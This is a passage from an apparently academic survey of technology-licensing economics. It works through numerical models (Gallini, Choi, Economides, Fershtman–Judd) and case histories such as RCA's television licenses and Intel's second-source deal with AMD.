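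All three effects kept their signs when Fosfuri divided the world into ten regions instead of seven, but their sizes were less stable. Licensing was now nearly three times as high with five rival suppliers as with none, instead of 50 percent higher, and the implied effect of moving from a 5 to a 10 percent share shrank to 14 percent.

The test can't fully rule out other explanations. Fosfuri points out that firms may also license widely to make their technology an industry standard, although this is less likely in mature chemicals. A process with many suppliers may simply be old and well understood, and therefore cheap to teach. Causation could also run the other way in the market share result, since a firm that intends to earn its money from licenses has less reason to build plants. The sample leaves out licensing by small firms and by specialist engineering companies such as Scientific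 Design, so the results mostly describe how large producers respond to rival sellers.

### Why tougher product competition can reduce licensing

Evidence from the pharmaceutical industry seems to contradict the chemical results. Moreira, Cabaleiro and Reichstein (2019), in *Licensing decision*, studied 227 American licensors from 1986 to 2005 and found that firms facing tougher competition in their product markets were more reluctant to license. The effect was weaker for firms that drew more on outside knowledge and stronger where firms had to make large investments they could not recover.

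The two studies measure different kinds of competition. Fosfuri counted the firms that could supply the technology. When there are more of them, refusing to license protects an owner less. Moreira and colleagues measured competition among firms that sell products. If that competition is tough, a licensee takes more sales from the owner and earns less profit with which to pay for the license.

The earlier example of an owner and a competitor with an older process shows how large the difference can be. When each firm chose how much to produce, the owner licensed its process, which saved 3 per unit, for a fixed fee. If the firms instead sell identical products and compete on price, competition is much tougher and the owner refuses to license for a fixed fee. Without a license, the owner can charge just under the competitor's cost of 20, sell 12 units at a margin of 3, and earn 36. With a license,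 both firms have a cost of 17 and undercut each other until the price is also 17. Neither then earns anything, so the competitor would pay nothing for the license.

Refusing to license is also more effective for drugs than for bulk chemicals. A drug patent often leaves no other source of the same molecule, and a licensee selling that molecule would be the licensor's most direct competitor. This makes the pharmaceutical result less surprising, and the result fits the finding by Chemmanur and colleagues that licensing is more common in concentrated industries.

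However, the number of product sellers is a poor guide to how tough competition is. In the model with two owners, adding a third producer makes licensing more attractive because another firm shares the loss from licensing. Adding more producers after the third makes licensing less attractive because the licensee's profit shrinks too. A researcher who finds more licensing in one industry than another needs to know whether the extra firms there sell technology, products or both.

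Two firms that sell to the same customers may take business from each other, but they may also be the firms best able to create new business by combining their technologies. *Firm Matching in the Market for Technology* (2017), a working paper, warns that data on the overlap between firms' products can mix up these two effects.

The owners' fear of losing sales has some direct support. Researchers reported at a 2013 innovation conference that firms that licensed out valuable technologies tended to have slower market share growth. These firms tried to make up for it with stronger payment terms, such as a minimum guaranteed revenue. Licensing may not have caused the slower growth, since a firm whose growth was already slowing might have turned to licensing for income.

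Moreira, Klueter and Tasselli, in *Competition, Technology Licensing-in, and Innovation*, followed 206 biopharmaceutical firms and found that they bought more licenses after rivals launched new products in their fields. Licensing gave them existing technology faster than they could develop their own. A firm under pressure from product rivals may therefore be more eager to buy technology just when similar firms are less willing to sell it.

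### Which firms license

Large samples of firms outside the chemical industry also suggest that owners without factories license more. *Patent Protection, Complementary Assets, and Firms' Incentives for Technology Licensing* (Arora and Ceccagnoli, 2006) used a 1994 Carnegie Mellon University survey of industrial research in the United States. About 40 percent of the firms that patented their inventions also licensed them, compared with 12 percent of those that did not.

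More effective patents, however, increased licensing only among firms that lacked the specialized factories or sales organizations needed to bring an invention to market. Firms that had these assets patented more when patents were more effective, but licensed less. A patent makes a license easier to sell, but it also makes it more profitable to keep the invention and sell the product without imitators, which matters more to a firm that can make and sell the product itself.

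This qualifies the argument about contracting costs. Stronger patents may greatly increase licensing if the owners are laboratories and engineering firms, but established producers may respond by licensing less. The survey covers a single year and takes each firm's factories and sales organization as given, so it can't show how patents affect which firms build them.

Contract manufacturers now rent out specialized laboratories and production capacity, so a small firm can launch a drug without building a plant or licensing the drug to a larger company. *Market for technology 2.0*, from the Fox School of Business, describes a study by Solon Moreira and colleagues of 66 such manufacturers and 787 drugmakers between 1995 and 2015. Greater use of contract manufacturers was associated with fewer drugs offered for license and fewer completed deals. American biopharmaceutical firms have cut their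 licensing deals by more than 60 percent since 2006, even as their research spending has grown.

Owners license less when they can rent production capacity, which supports the idea that a lack of capacity pushes them toward licensing. This result also makes the laboratory's behavior in the two-owner game harder to predict, because a laboratory that can hire a factory might sell the product itself and then have its own sales to protect.

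Firms with plenty of capacity also license technologies that they don't plan to use. IESE Business School reports that licensing rises by 12 percent in the year after an acquisition, as the buyer looks for outside partners to develop the technologies it acquired. A buyer that would otherwise leave a technology unused loses few of its own sales by licensing it.

Firms also appear to be selective about who learns from them. Patent citations, which record the earlier inventions a new patent builds on, are a common measure of how knowledge spreads. In *Creative Construction*, Fadeev (2024) found that most of a firm's citations come from a small group of its business partners, and that this concentration has increased since 2000. Fadeev interprets the pattern as deliberate sharing between firms that work together. If this reading is correct, some of what economists have counted as leaks to competitors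 may be knowledge that firms chose to share with suppliers and customers.

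## Can a firm share technology to head off a threat?

The chemical producers licensed partly because another supplier would have collected the fee if they had refused. An owner with no such competitor may still license if it expects somebody to invent a substitute. Gallini (1984), in *Deterrence by market sharing*, showed that a firm already in the market (the incumbent) can gain by licensing a possible entrant before the entrant does its own research. The license gives the entrant a profitable business, so it has less reason to look for a better technology.

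### Licensing a firm that could invent its own technology

The monopolist earns 0.250 alone and 0.111 if it shares the market with one equal competitor. Suppose one other firm could develop an equally good technology at a cost of K. It would earn 0.111 from its sales, so the research is profitable only if K is below 0.111.

If the research cost K is 0.05, the other firm will enter whatever the incumbent does, and will earn 0.061 after paying for its research. The incumbent earns 0.111 if it refuses to license. If it offers a license for a fee of 0.05, the entrant does as well as it would with its own technology, and the incumbent earns 0.161. If K is 0.15, the other firm would lose money on the research, so there is no threat, and the incumbent refuses to license and earns 0.250.

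The gain of 0.05 is the cost saved by not inventing the same thing twice. Gallini and Winter treat this saving as a reason to license before research begins, separate from the cheaper production that a license can bring afterward. The incumbent can do a little better with a royalty of 0.125 per unit and no fee, which earns it 0.172 and leaves the entrant 0.0625. The royalty can't go much higher, because the entrant would then do better by developing its own technology.

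These figures assume that the entrant could have its technology ready at once. Suppose instead that the research costs only 0.01 but takes half of the market's life, and that an incumbent that refuses to license has the market to itself until then. Refusing earns it 0.181 and a fixed-fee license at most 0.177, so it does better to refuse even though the entrant is certain to arrive. Adding a small royalty to the fee raises the income from licensing to about 0.182, which is almost the same as refusing. If the research takes just as long but costs 0.05, a fixed-fee license earns 0.217, compared with 0.181 from refusing.

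The incumbent also has to judge whether the threat is real. A firm whose research would cost 0.15 has an incentive to claim that it would cost 0.05, because the resulting license would earn it 0.061. An incumbent that always licenses in response to this claim earns 0.161, whether or not the claim is true. One that always refuses earns 0.111 when the threat is real and 0.250 when it is a bluff. Refusing is better unless the chance that the threat is real exceeds 64 percent.

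The entrant may also be trying to develop a better technology than the incumbent's. Suppose the research costs 0.08 and has a one-half chance of producing a technology that drives the incumbent out of the market. Without a license, the entrant expects to gain 0.045 from trying, and the incumbent expects to earn 0.125. With a license, the entrant already has a business worth 0.111, so success would add only 0.139 to its profit. A one-half chance of that is worth 0.069, which is less than the research costs, so the entrant drops the research. The incumbent can charge a fee of 0.066 and earn 0.177, including the fee.

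A firm has less to gain from an invention that replaces profits it already earns. Economists call this the replacement effect and trace it to Arrow's 1962 paper.

It is hard to tell whether firms often license for this reason, because outsiders can see a license but not the research it prevented. Hasson (2004), in *Horizontal Licensing*, an undergraduate thesis at Duke University, reports that nearly 60 percent of semiconductor firms voluntarily license competitors. Gallini's argument could explain that figure, but so could competition among several owners to sell similar technology. Licensing can also continue from an earlier legal obligation. A 1956 antitrust settlement forced IBM to license its patents to competitors, and IBM kept doing so after the obligation ended in 1961.

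### Choosing which competitor to face

A patent owner can't keep competitors out once its patent expires, but it may be able to influence which ones enter. *Choosing the Competition and Patent Licensing* (Rockett, 1990) studies a monopolist whose patent is about to expire while a weak firm and a strong one wait to enter. By licensing the weak firm early, the monopolist can make the market too crowded for the strong one.

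Suppose the patent has one year left, the market will last four years after that, and the price is again 1 − Q. The monopolist and the strong firm both produce at no cost, but the strong firm must spend 0.40 to enter. The weak firm's production costs 0.2 per unit, but it can enter for 0.10 because it already owns most of a suitable plant.

If the monopolist grants no license, the strong firm enters as soon as the patent expires. It earns 0.111 a year, or 0.444 over the four years after that, which covers its entry cost. The weak firm stays out because it would earn only 0.010 a year against two stronger competitors. The monopolist earns 0.250 in the last year of the patent and 0.111 in each year after it, for a total of 0.694.

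If the monopolist licenses the weak firm in the patent's last year, the weak firm is already producing when the patent expires. The strong firm would then earn only 0.090 a year, or 0.36 in total, so it stays out. The monopolist earns 0.160 in each of the five years, or 0.80 in total, and can also charge up to 0.10 for the license. Buyers get a lower price during the last year of the patent, but for the next four years they pay 0.40 instead of 0.333.

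The scheme works only if the strong firm's entry cost falls between 0.36 and 0.444. Below that range the strong firm enters anyway, and above it the monopolist needs no protection. Rockett gives examples in which the choice of competitor seems to have been an important motive. Case histories can show that a license fits this strategy, but not how common the strategy is.

An incumbent can also license its technology to a rival to keep a third firm out, as Hasson showed. Suppose one incumbent produces at no cost, the other has a cost of 0.2 per unit, and an entrant with no production cost must pay 0.08 to enter. Without a license, the entrant would earn 0.090 before paying the entry cost, so it would enter, leaving the incumbents with 0.100 between them. If the efficient incumbent licenses its process to the other, the entrant would face two efficient firms and earn only 0.0625, so it stays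 out and the incumbents earn 0.222 together. Merging would work less well, because the entrant would then face only one firm, earn 0.111, and enter.

### When the licensee overtakes the licensor

A license may reduce a firm's wish to invent while improving its ability to do so. Choi (1995), in *A Dynamic Analysis of Licensing*, criticized Gallini's argument for assuming that a firm's current technology does not affect how well it can invent the next one. In practice, most inventions build on earlier ones.

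Suppose that the entrant with a one-half chance of success learns enough from the license to raise its chance to 70 percent. Research is then worth 0.097 to it, more than the cost of 0.08, so it takes the license and keeps inventing. The incumbent can expect to earn 0.117 by licensing, less than the 0.125 it can expect by refusing.

Choi used the term "boomerang" effect for the danger that a licensee will use the technology to overtake its licensor. Choi argued that this danger alone isn't enough reason for a firm to withhold its best technology, because a licensee that expects to win the next round of invention will pay a higher fee for that prospect, which compensates the licensor. The danger becomes a reason to withhold technology when the contract can't specify the know-how it covers.

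In Choi's model, the two firms sell in separate markets, so the license doesn't reduce the licensor's current sales. The licensor can transfer either its newest technology or an older version. The newest technology makes the licensee's production cheaper and gives the licensee some chance of being first with the next product. A court can't tell which version the licensor delivered.

Suppose the licensee is a monopolist in a market where the price is 1 − Q when it sells Q units. Its cost is 0.2 per unit with the newest technology and 0.4 with the older one, so it earns 0.16 or 0.09 before paying for the license. The next product will be worth 0.1 in each of the two markets. The licensee has a 30 percent chance of developing it first if it has the newest technology, and no chance otherwise. If a court could enforce delivery of the newest technology, the licensee would pay 0.22 for it. The licensor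 would keep a 70 percent chance of developing the next product first, worth 0.14, for an expected total of 0.36. If it licensed the older technology, it would expect 0.29.

Without enforcement, a licensor that has already collected a fixed fee does better to deliver the older version, because this avoids an expected loss of 0.06 in the race. The licensee foresees this and pays only for the older version. A royalty can solve the problem, since a licensee with lower costs sells more and pays more royalties. In this example, however, the royalty would have to be 0.6 per unit to get the licensor to deliver the newer version. That would reduce the licensee's sales so much that the deal would be worth less than a license for the older version.

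A grant-back clause reduces the temptation. It requires the licensee to share any improvements with the licensor, so if the licensee invents the next product, both firms can sell it, each in its own market. The licensor then risks losing only the licensee's market, and a royalty of 0.3 is enough.

| Licensee's chance of inventing the next product | Grant-back clause | Royalty needed to ensure delivery of the newest technology | Technology licensed | Licensor expects |
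|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | No | 0.2 | Newest | 0.350 |
| 10 percent | Yes | 0.1 | Newest | 0.358 |
| 30 percent | No | 0.6 | Older | 0.290 |
| 30 percent | Yes | 0.3 | Newest | 0.338 |

Competition authorities have worried that grant-back clauses weaken the licensee's reason to do research. In Choi's model they do, but the clause can still benefit the two firms. If the next invention is fairly easy, both firms would probably have made it without the clause, so the clause prevents duplication. If the invention is hard, two independent attempts are more valuable and the clause does more harm. In the model, research costs are spread evenly between zero and n times the value of the prize, and the clause stops being worthwhile once n passes about 2.5. That threshold assumes the licensee gets the newest technology with or without the clause. If it would otherwise get only the older version,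 the clause raises the firms' combined gain from research at any level of difficulty.

Choi cites older studies that fit the theory. Caves and colleagues reported in 1983 that 43 percent of license agreements contained grant-back clauses. Davies found in 1977 that British companies with radically new products preferred to license earlier generations of technology to Indian firms. A senior manager at Genetics Institute, an American biotechnology company, told researchers that the company did not license its most advanced technology to outsiders. South Korea dropped its restrictions on the terms of foreign licenses around 1980, when its firms were finding it harder to get up-to-date technology.

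None of this evidence separates the fear of being overtaken from other motives. A licensor would want its licensees' improvements even without that fear, and older technology may be cheaper to teach or better suited to a smaller market. India's limits on payments led some suppliers to include less in the package, which could also explain the British firms' behavior.

### RCA's licenses at home and in Japan

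The Radio Corporation of America, or RCA, did more than any other American company to develop television. It earned much of its money from patents, and its licenses seem to have held back some rivals and helped others grow.

From the late 1920s, RCA licensed its patents to American manufacturers as a package. A manufacturer paid royalties on the whole package even if it used only some of the patents, so inventing a substitute for one of them saved it little or nothing. Most other companies found radio research uneconomic. The US Justice Department sued, and the case ended in a court judgment in 1958. Victor Hansen, the head of the department's antitrust division, said RCA's alleged practices had the effect of "discouraging other manufacturers from realizing their full research, manufacturing and profit potentialities" (Television Digest, 1958). RCA admitted no wrongdoing. If the charge was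 right, RCA's licenses suppressed its rivals' research much as Gallini's theory predicts, but through the terms of payment rather than by making licensees content with their business.

Like other American companies shut out of the Japanese market, RCA, General Electric and Westinghouse licensed their black-and-white television technology to Japanese firms, according to *The Destruction of the American Television Industry* (kwharbaugh, 2005), a blog post sharply critical of the licensors. The post dates RCA's color license to 1962. RCA also appears to have helped Japanese firms with black-and-white and later color sets through a Tokyo laboratory, according to *Re: Japanese Television History* (Limberg, 2006), a recollection on an engineering mailing list.

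Japanese companies then moved into the American market, starting with small, cheap sets. Their share of American black-and-white television sales rose from under 1 percent in 1960 to 72 percent in 1972. RCA's television business passed to General Electric in 1986 and soon afterward to the French company Thomson. According to the jacket of Sobel's *RCA* (1986), a history of the company, RCA had licensed enough technology to the Japanese to let them damage the whole American consumer electronics industry.

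By the time of the color license, a 1958 judgment prevented RCA from using some contract terms that might have protected it. According to Television Digest's summary, the judgment barred RCA, with limited exceptions, from requiring grant-backs. It also barred RCA from licensing any patent, foreign or domestic, on the understanding that the licensee would limit its exports. RCA therefore could not license Japanese firms for Japan alone, the usual way for a licensor to protect its home market. Time reported that RCA also had to put about 100 color patents into a royalty-free pool for American manufacturers, which may have made foreign royalties more attractive.

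RCA is the usual example of a firm hurt by its own licensing, but it only partly fits Choi's model. In the model, the licensee wins the race to invent the next product. The Japanese television makers, apart from Sony, won their first American customers by making existing products more cheaply, and RCA and Zenith still produced most of the new television technology into the 1970s. RCA therefore lost at first mainly through rent dissipation. Choi mentions video recorders and semiconductors, not televisions, as the critics' most prominent cases.

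Refusing to license might not have saved RCA either, because Japanese firms had access to European technology. RCA had also spent its attention and money on computers, carpets and car rental while its position in television declined. The royalties were substantial, and RCA might reasonably have taken them even if it had foreseen the risk. Choi similarly argues that a licensor that is later overtaken may have taken a calculated risk and lost.

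### Sharing research before there is a product

Rivals can also share results partway through a research project. Erkal and Minehart (2008), in *Optimal Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of Research and Development*, asked whether two firms become more or less willing to do this as they get closer to the market. In their model, both firms work through the same series of equally difficult steps, and neither can sell a product until it has finished them all. Whenever one firm is ahead, it can offer to sell a completed step to the other. They make a deal if it raises their combined value.

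Suppose there are two steps, each taking a firm two years on average. Research costs each firm 0.5 a year, and the firms discount future money at 20 percent a year. In a large market, a firm selling alone earns 1.6 a year, and if both sell, each earns 0.5. In a smaller market, the figures are 1.2 and 0.4. The table gives the combined value of the two firms with and without sharing the step.

| | Leader has finished one step, the other firm none | Leader has finished both steps, the other firm one |
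|---|---|---|
| Large market | 3.45 if they share, 2.79 if not | 5.00 if they share, 5.14 if not |
| Smaller market | 2.50 if they share, 2.71 if not | 4.00 if they share, 3.86 if not |

In the large market, the firms share the early step but not the late one. Once the leader has a product, it earns a monopoly income of 1.6 a year while the other firm spends 0.5 on research, which leaves the two with a combined 1.1. Sharing would reduce that to 1.0. Earlier on, either firm could still finish first, and sharing lets one of them start selling sooner.

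In the smaller market, the pattern reverses. A firm that falls two steps behind quits because it has too much research left for too little profit. The leader would then have the market to itself for good, and the chance of that is worth more to it than sharing the first step, so it holds that step back. If the other firm completes a step before the leader finishes, it is close enough to the end to keep going. The leader can no longer drive it out, so the firms share the last step to save the cost of repeating it.

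Erkal and Minehart proved that, in the two-step model, firms become less willing to share as research progresses if a lagging firm would never quit. They found the same with three steps. The result can fail if one firm is much worse at the later research than at the earlier. Stronger patents encourage sharing in the model because a firm that has to work around its rival's patent will pay more for a license. But if the extra cost of working around the patent would make the lagging firm quit, stronger patents can discourage sharing.

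The available evidence is closer to the large-market pattern. Erkal and Minehart cite a 2004 study by Oxley and Sampson, which found that direct competitors in electronics and telecommunications equipment were reluctant to add joint manufacturing or marketing to their research alliances. That reluctance could also reflect a fear, at any stage of the research, that partners will become stronger rivals. Lerner and Merges found in 1998 that most biotechnology alliances began at the earliest stages of research, before animal studies. A simpler explanation for this may be that the small firms in those alliances needed money most at that point. Erkal and Minehart say that little earlier research had followed how alliances change as projects advance, and neither study can show whether the same two rivals would have shared more or less a few years later.

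## How do market-share goals change the decision?

In these models, firms share or withhold technology depending on which earns them more profit. Many managers also aim for market share, which can push a firm toward or away from licensing depending on how it measures share. Product share is the portion of industry sales that the firm makes itself, while technology share is the portion that uses its technology, including sales by other firms. A license usually lowers product share and raises technology share. A company that releases an open-weight AI model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, may likewise lose sales while its technology spreads.

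### One license, two market shares

In the game with two owners, the price is 1 − Q, production costs nothing, and each owner starts with half of the sales. If one owner licenses its process to a newcomer, the three firms split sales equally. The licensor's product share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, but its technology share rises from 1/2 to 2/3 because the newcomer also uses its process. The licensor's profit rises by 1/72, or about 0.014.

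Suppose the firm still sets its output to maximize profit, but chooses whether to license by maximizing profit plus w times its market share. If it counts product share, the share it loses by licensing lowers this sum by w/6, so it licenses only when w is below 1/12. At w = 1/12, the firm would give up 0.75 percent of its profit for one more percentage point of share, so even a modest concern for product share is enough to stop the deal. If it counts technology share instead, the share it gains by licensing adds w/6 to the gain in profit, and the firm licenses at any w.

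A technology-share goal can even lead a firm to accept deals that lose money. If the contract and the teaching cost 0.05, the license lowers profit by 0.036, but a firm with w above about 0.22 will still grant it.

Both owners can earn more if both have a product-share goal. When w is above 0.21 for each of them, neither licenses, whatever the other does, and each earns 0.111. If both care only about profit, both license and each earns 0.080.

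The largest technology share isn't always the most profitable one, even for an inventor with no product of its own. In the earlier example based on Sandrini, the inventor whose process cost 13 earned more by licensing only the high-cost firm than by licensing both. Licensing only that firm covers 31 percent of the industry's sales. An inventor that cared enough about technology share would cut its royalty, license both firms and accept the lower income.

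### Managers paid for sales

Owners who want only profit may still have reason to hire managers who chase sales. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, studied firms whose owners pay managers for both profit and sales revenue. A manager paid partly for revenue acts as if production cost less than it does, and so produces more. If the rival's manager knows this, the rival produces less.

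In the market where the price is 32 − Q and both firms have a cost of 20 per unit, each firm makes 4 units and earns 16 if both managers maximize profit. If one owner instead bases its manager's pay 85 percent on profit and 15 percent on revenue, that manager treats a unit as costing 17 and makes 6 units, and the rival cuts its output to 3. The first firm then earns 18 and the rival 9. But the rival's owner has the same incentive. When both owners choose the best contract for themselves, each bases 12 percent of the manager's pay on revenue, and each firm makes 4.8 units and earns 11.52, less than the original 16.

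Hsu and Wang worked out how such pay affects licensing. When one of two firms has a process that saves 3 per unit, a fixed-fee license raises their joint profit from 45 to 50 if managers maximize profit. If owners set their managers' pay strategically, the same license lowers joint profit from 38.2 to 36, so the firm keeps the process. Aggressive managers make a cost advantage worth more to the firm that has it, and they leave less profit for a licensee to earn once costs are equal. In this market, the largest saving that the owner will license for a fixed fee drops from 8 to about 2.2. With such pay, a saving of 6 or more is also enough to drive the competitor out of the market, so the owner has no reason to license it for a royalty either.

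Paying managers for sales may also change the form of a license. An inventor that produces nothing usually earns more from a fixed fee than from a royalty, but Saracho (2002), in *Patent Licensing Under Strategic Delegation*, showed that managers' incentives can reverse this. This is another possible explanation for why royalties are so common.

The theory depends on how firms compete. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms sell differentiated products and compete on price, owners want their managers to keep prices high, so the managers' pay penalizes sales. The theory also requires that rivals know the terms of a manager's pay and that owners can't secretly change them.

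Ritz (2005), in *Strategic incentives for market share*, found from 2004 shareholder statements that General Motors, Ford, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch based executive pay partly on market share, but acknowledged that this evidence is selective. Chopin, in *Executive compensation in oligopolies*, tested the theory on pay data and could not confirm it, although most firms in the study rewarded managers for higher profits. Paying managers for sales may therefore lead some firms to refuse to license, but nobody has shown that this is common.

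Whether a manager agrees to license also depends on how the contract defines sales. In the two-owner game, a license lowers the licensor's income from its own product but raises its total income, including the fee. A manager would therefore reject the license if paid on product sales but accept it if paid on total revenue.

### Learning by producing

A firm may also want market share because it learns from making the product. Intel fought for sales of EPROMs, a type of memory chip, during a slump in the mid-1980s. It told shareholders in its 1986 annual report that gaining share had been "expensive but necessary" because it used these high-volume chips to develop its manufacturing process.

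Learning from production doesn't always make licensing unprofitable. Suppose each unit an owner makes now cuts its later costs by 0.1. If the newcomer in the two-owner game learns just as much, it will pay a higher fee for the chance to learn, and licensing is still profitable. But if the newcomer has no later use for the experience, the licensor earns 0.130, including the value of what it learns, compared with 0.134 if it refuses. In this example, refusing is better once the learning from each unit is worth more than about 0.07, roughly a fifth of the price before any license.

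A newcomer that does learn may also become a stronger competitor later, as in Choi's model.

### When more users make a product more valuable

Technology share matters most for products with network effects, which become more valuable to each buyer as more people use them. A video recorder is worth more when many people own the same kind, because film companies then release more titles for it.

Economides (1996) showed in *Network externalities, complementarities, and invitations to enter* that the sole owner of a technology that becomes more valuable as more people use it may gain by giving it to competitors. Suppose the price is 1 − Q + 0.8S, where Q is firms' total sales and S is the total buyers expect. Production costs nothing, and buyers' expectations are correct.

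If the owner could commit to an output level, it would sell 2.5 units at a price of 0.50 and earn 1.25. But buyers would not believe a promise alone. If they expected sales of 2.5, the price would be 3 − Q, where Q is the number of units actually sold, and the owner would earn more (2.25) by selling only 1.5 units at 1.50 each. Buyers foresee this and expect less. The only expectation a lone owner would fulfill is 0.833 units, sold at 0.833 each for a profit of 0.694.

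Inviting competitors solves the problem because buyers know that several firms will produce more than one firm would. In the model, the owner sets its output first and the invited rivals respond.

| Rivals invited | Total sales | Price | Owner earns if the license is free | Owner earns if it charges the rivals' whole profit as a fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.694 | 0.694 |
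| One | 1.875 | 0.625 | 0.781 | 1.172 |
| Two | 2.500 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 1.250 |
| Three | 2.917 | 0.417 | 0.694 | 1.215 |

If the owner lets one rival use the technology for free, its market share falls from 100 percent to 67 percent, but its sales rise from 0.833 to 1.25 units. If it can charge a fee, it earns the most with two rivals, and that is the same amount it would have earned by committing to a large output.

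A free license is worthwhile only if the network effect is strong. If the price is 1 − Q + 0.5S instead, a free license to one rival cuts the owner's profit from 0.444 to 0.320, whereas a license with a fee would raise it to 0.480.

Royalties are less useful here than in a market without network effects. With the stronger network effect and one rival, the owner earns 0.893 from the best royalty and 1.172 from a fixed fee. A royalty discourages the rival from producing, but the owner invited the rival in order to raise output.

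The case for free licenses also depends on the owner choosing its output first. Economides says that the result holds when all firms choose at the same time, but the printed condition for that case contains an algebra error. With the error corrected, free licensing would be profitable only if an extra expected sale raised the price by more than an extra actual sale lowered it. In the example with the stronger network effect, a free license to one rival would cut the owner's profit from 0.694 to 0.510, so the owner would have to charge a fee to gain from licensing.

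Economides discusses two cases. In April 1987, IBM introduced the Micro Channel Architecture, a new system for passing data between the parts of a personal computer, and kept it exclusive to its own machines. Few other firms made parts that worked with it, and in 1989 IBM announced that it would license the system for free. Some commentators similarly blame the failure of Sony's Betamax video format in the United States on the company's neglect of network effects, and Economides suggests that free licenses to competitors might have saved it. Neither case tests the model, and Economides doesn't report whether free licensing rescued IBM's system.

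### When almost everyone already buys

Economides's market can keep growing as buyers' expectations rise. In *Strategic Intellectual Property Sharing*, Niculescu, Wu and Xu (2016) model a market with a limited number of possible buyers. A software company decides whether to give a rival free access to its platform, which the rival needs to build a competing product. The rival's product is lower in quality, the firms compete on price, and users of both products count toward the same network.

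Suppose the rival's product has one-fifth of the incumbent's quality. The strength of the network effect, γ, runs from 0 to 1.

| Strength of network effect (γ) | Incumbent earns with a closed platform | Incumbent earns with an open platform |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.278 | 0.262 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.528 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.761 |

At 0.5, an incumbent with a closed platform sells to everyone at 0.50. If it opens the platform, it charges 0.65 and sells to 81 percent of buyers, while the rival sells to the rest at 0.10. The rival's low-priced sales keep every buyer on the network, so the incumbent can charge more to the people who value the product most. The incumbent's profit rises even though it loses product share and gains no technology share, since everyone already used its technology.

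When γ is 0.9, the closed platform already serves everyone at a price of 0.90. A rival therefore can't enlarge the network, and its hard competition for the same buyers forces the incumbent's price down to 0.78. With a rival of this quality, opening pays only when γ is between 0.20 and about 0.68. When Niculescu and colleagues assumed an unlimited supply of new buyers, opening paid at any γ above 0.20, much as in Economides's model.

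The model also lets the rival choose its quality, which depends on how much know-how the incumbent shares and how well the rival can use it. The incumbent shares just enough to make entry worthwhile. It may have to share a lot with a weak rival, but it won't share anything with a very capable one if the network effect is weak.

### Licensing a second supplier

A buyer may hesitate to adopt a technology that only one firm can supply. Semiconductor companies long dealt with this by licensing a second source, another manufacturer that makes the same chip. The second source can add capacity, keep deliveries coming if the first factory has trouble, and protect buyers from the technology's owner.

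*Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) studies buyers who must spend money before they can use a product. Suppose a chip costs 2 to make and is worth 10 to a computer maker, which must first spend 4 designing its machine around it. After that, a sole supplier can charge 10. The computer maker expects this and never adopts the chip, so the supplier earns nothing. If a second source will later hold the price to 5, the computer maker gains 1 and adopts the chip. Even if the original supplier gets only half of the sales and no royalty, it earns 1.50.

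In this example, the owner can't reimburse the design cost. Farrell and Gallini found that when setup costs are small, the owner can typically earn as much without committing to later prices as it would by committing. A second source is valuable when those costs are large.

Shepard (1987), in *Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies*, made a related argument about quality, drawing partly on the semiconductor industry. A contract can fix a chip's price but can't fully specify its quality, so a lone supplier can't credibly promise to keep quality high. Licensing a second supplier forces the two to compete on quality, which increases demand. The owner may therefore gain from a license even if splitting production raises the industry's costs.

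### Intel and AMD

Intel used a second source to win adoption for its microprocessors and then stopped sharing its technology. Around 1980, it was trying to make its 8086 processor design the standard for a new generation of computers. According to the Supreme Court of California's *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. v. Intel Corp* (1994), Intel expected that success would also guarantee sales of the 8086's successors. The Los Angeles Times' *Advanced Micro Wins a Round in Fight With Intel* (1990) recounts that computer makers, notably IBM, wanted to buy their processors from more than one company.

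Intel approached Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), a smaller chipmaker that was planning to enter the market with Zilog. Under a ten-year agreement signed in February 1982, each company could make chips the other had developed, in return for royalties and chips of its own. The deal gave Intel a second source and took a partner away from a competing design. AMD went on to produce the 8086 and two successors, the 80186 and 80286.

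In mid-1984, Intel decided to be the only supplier of its next processor, the 80386, or 386. To avoid handing it over to AMD, Intel would accept no more of AMD's products in exchange. It kept the decision secret because it feared that customers would buy fewer chips if they knew there would be no second source, and because it wanted to stop AMD from joining a competitor. The court quoted an Intel passage describing the strategy as "to keep talking". AMD kept believing for about two years that the agreement had a future.

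Secrecy let Intel keep some of the benefit of a second source without facing its competition, because buyers who expected AMD to make the 386 had less reason to worry about relying on Intel. The agreement gave those buyers a weak guarantee. It obliged Intel to negotiate in good faith, but an arbitrator later found that it had not bound Intel to accept the AMD products that would have earned AMD the right to make the 386.

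By the time the 386 appeared in 1986, Intel also had less need to reassure customers. According to the computing-history newsletter Abort Retry Fail, IBM was then trying to make its own semiconductors, and Compaq, another major customer, was not very worried about having a second source. Smaller customers did have trouble. Tech Monitor reported at the time that some buyers, particularly in the Far East, were said to be getting no 386 chips. The moderator of the Computer History Museum's *Intel 386 Microprocessor Marketing Oral History Panel* (2008) described the decision as a break with a long-standing industry tradition.

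Intel's change of policy fits the difference between the two kinds of share. In 1982 Intel was still trying to establish its technology in the market, and a license could help. Once computer makers and their customers depended on the design, another license could add little to Intel's technology share but would have reduced its product share in the very profitable 386. The Los Angeles Times reported that the chip could bring in as much as $1 billion in 1990.

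AMD copied the function of the 386 by studying the chip, and began selling its own version in March 1991. By then, Intel had gone more than four and a half years without that competitor. The arbitrator blamed part of the delay on AMD's slowness and refused it the hundreds of millions of dollars it wanted for lost profits. But he found that Intel had acted in bad faith, and gave AMD a permanent, royalty-free license to any Intel technology in its version of the 386. The California court upheld that license in 1994.

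A dissenting judge pointed out that this left Intel with a stronger competitor than the original deal would have. As a second source, AMD would have paid royalties and sold a chip identical to Intel's. Instead, it paid nothing and said that its own chip performed better than Intel's.

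## How do firms choose between exporting, subsidiaries, joint ventures and licenses abroad?

Intel could stop sharing its designs because it could make the chips itself and sell them to computer makers anywhere. A firm can't always serve a foreign market from home, because shipping may cost too much or a tariff may make its products too expensive. It then has to send its know-how abroad and decide who will own the plant that uses it.

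### Why firms like to own the plant

*Technology Gap and International Knowledge Transfer* (Hovhannisyan, 2012) reports that around two-thirds of American royalty and license fee receipts come from within companies, mostly from foreign subsidiaries paying their parents. Economists call it internalization when a firm keeps a transfer in-house instead of selling the technology to an independent company.

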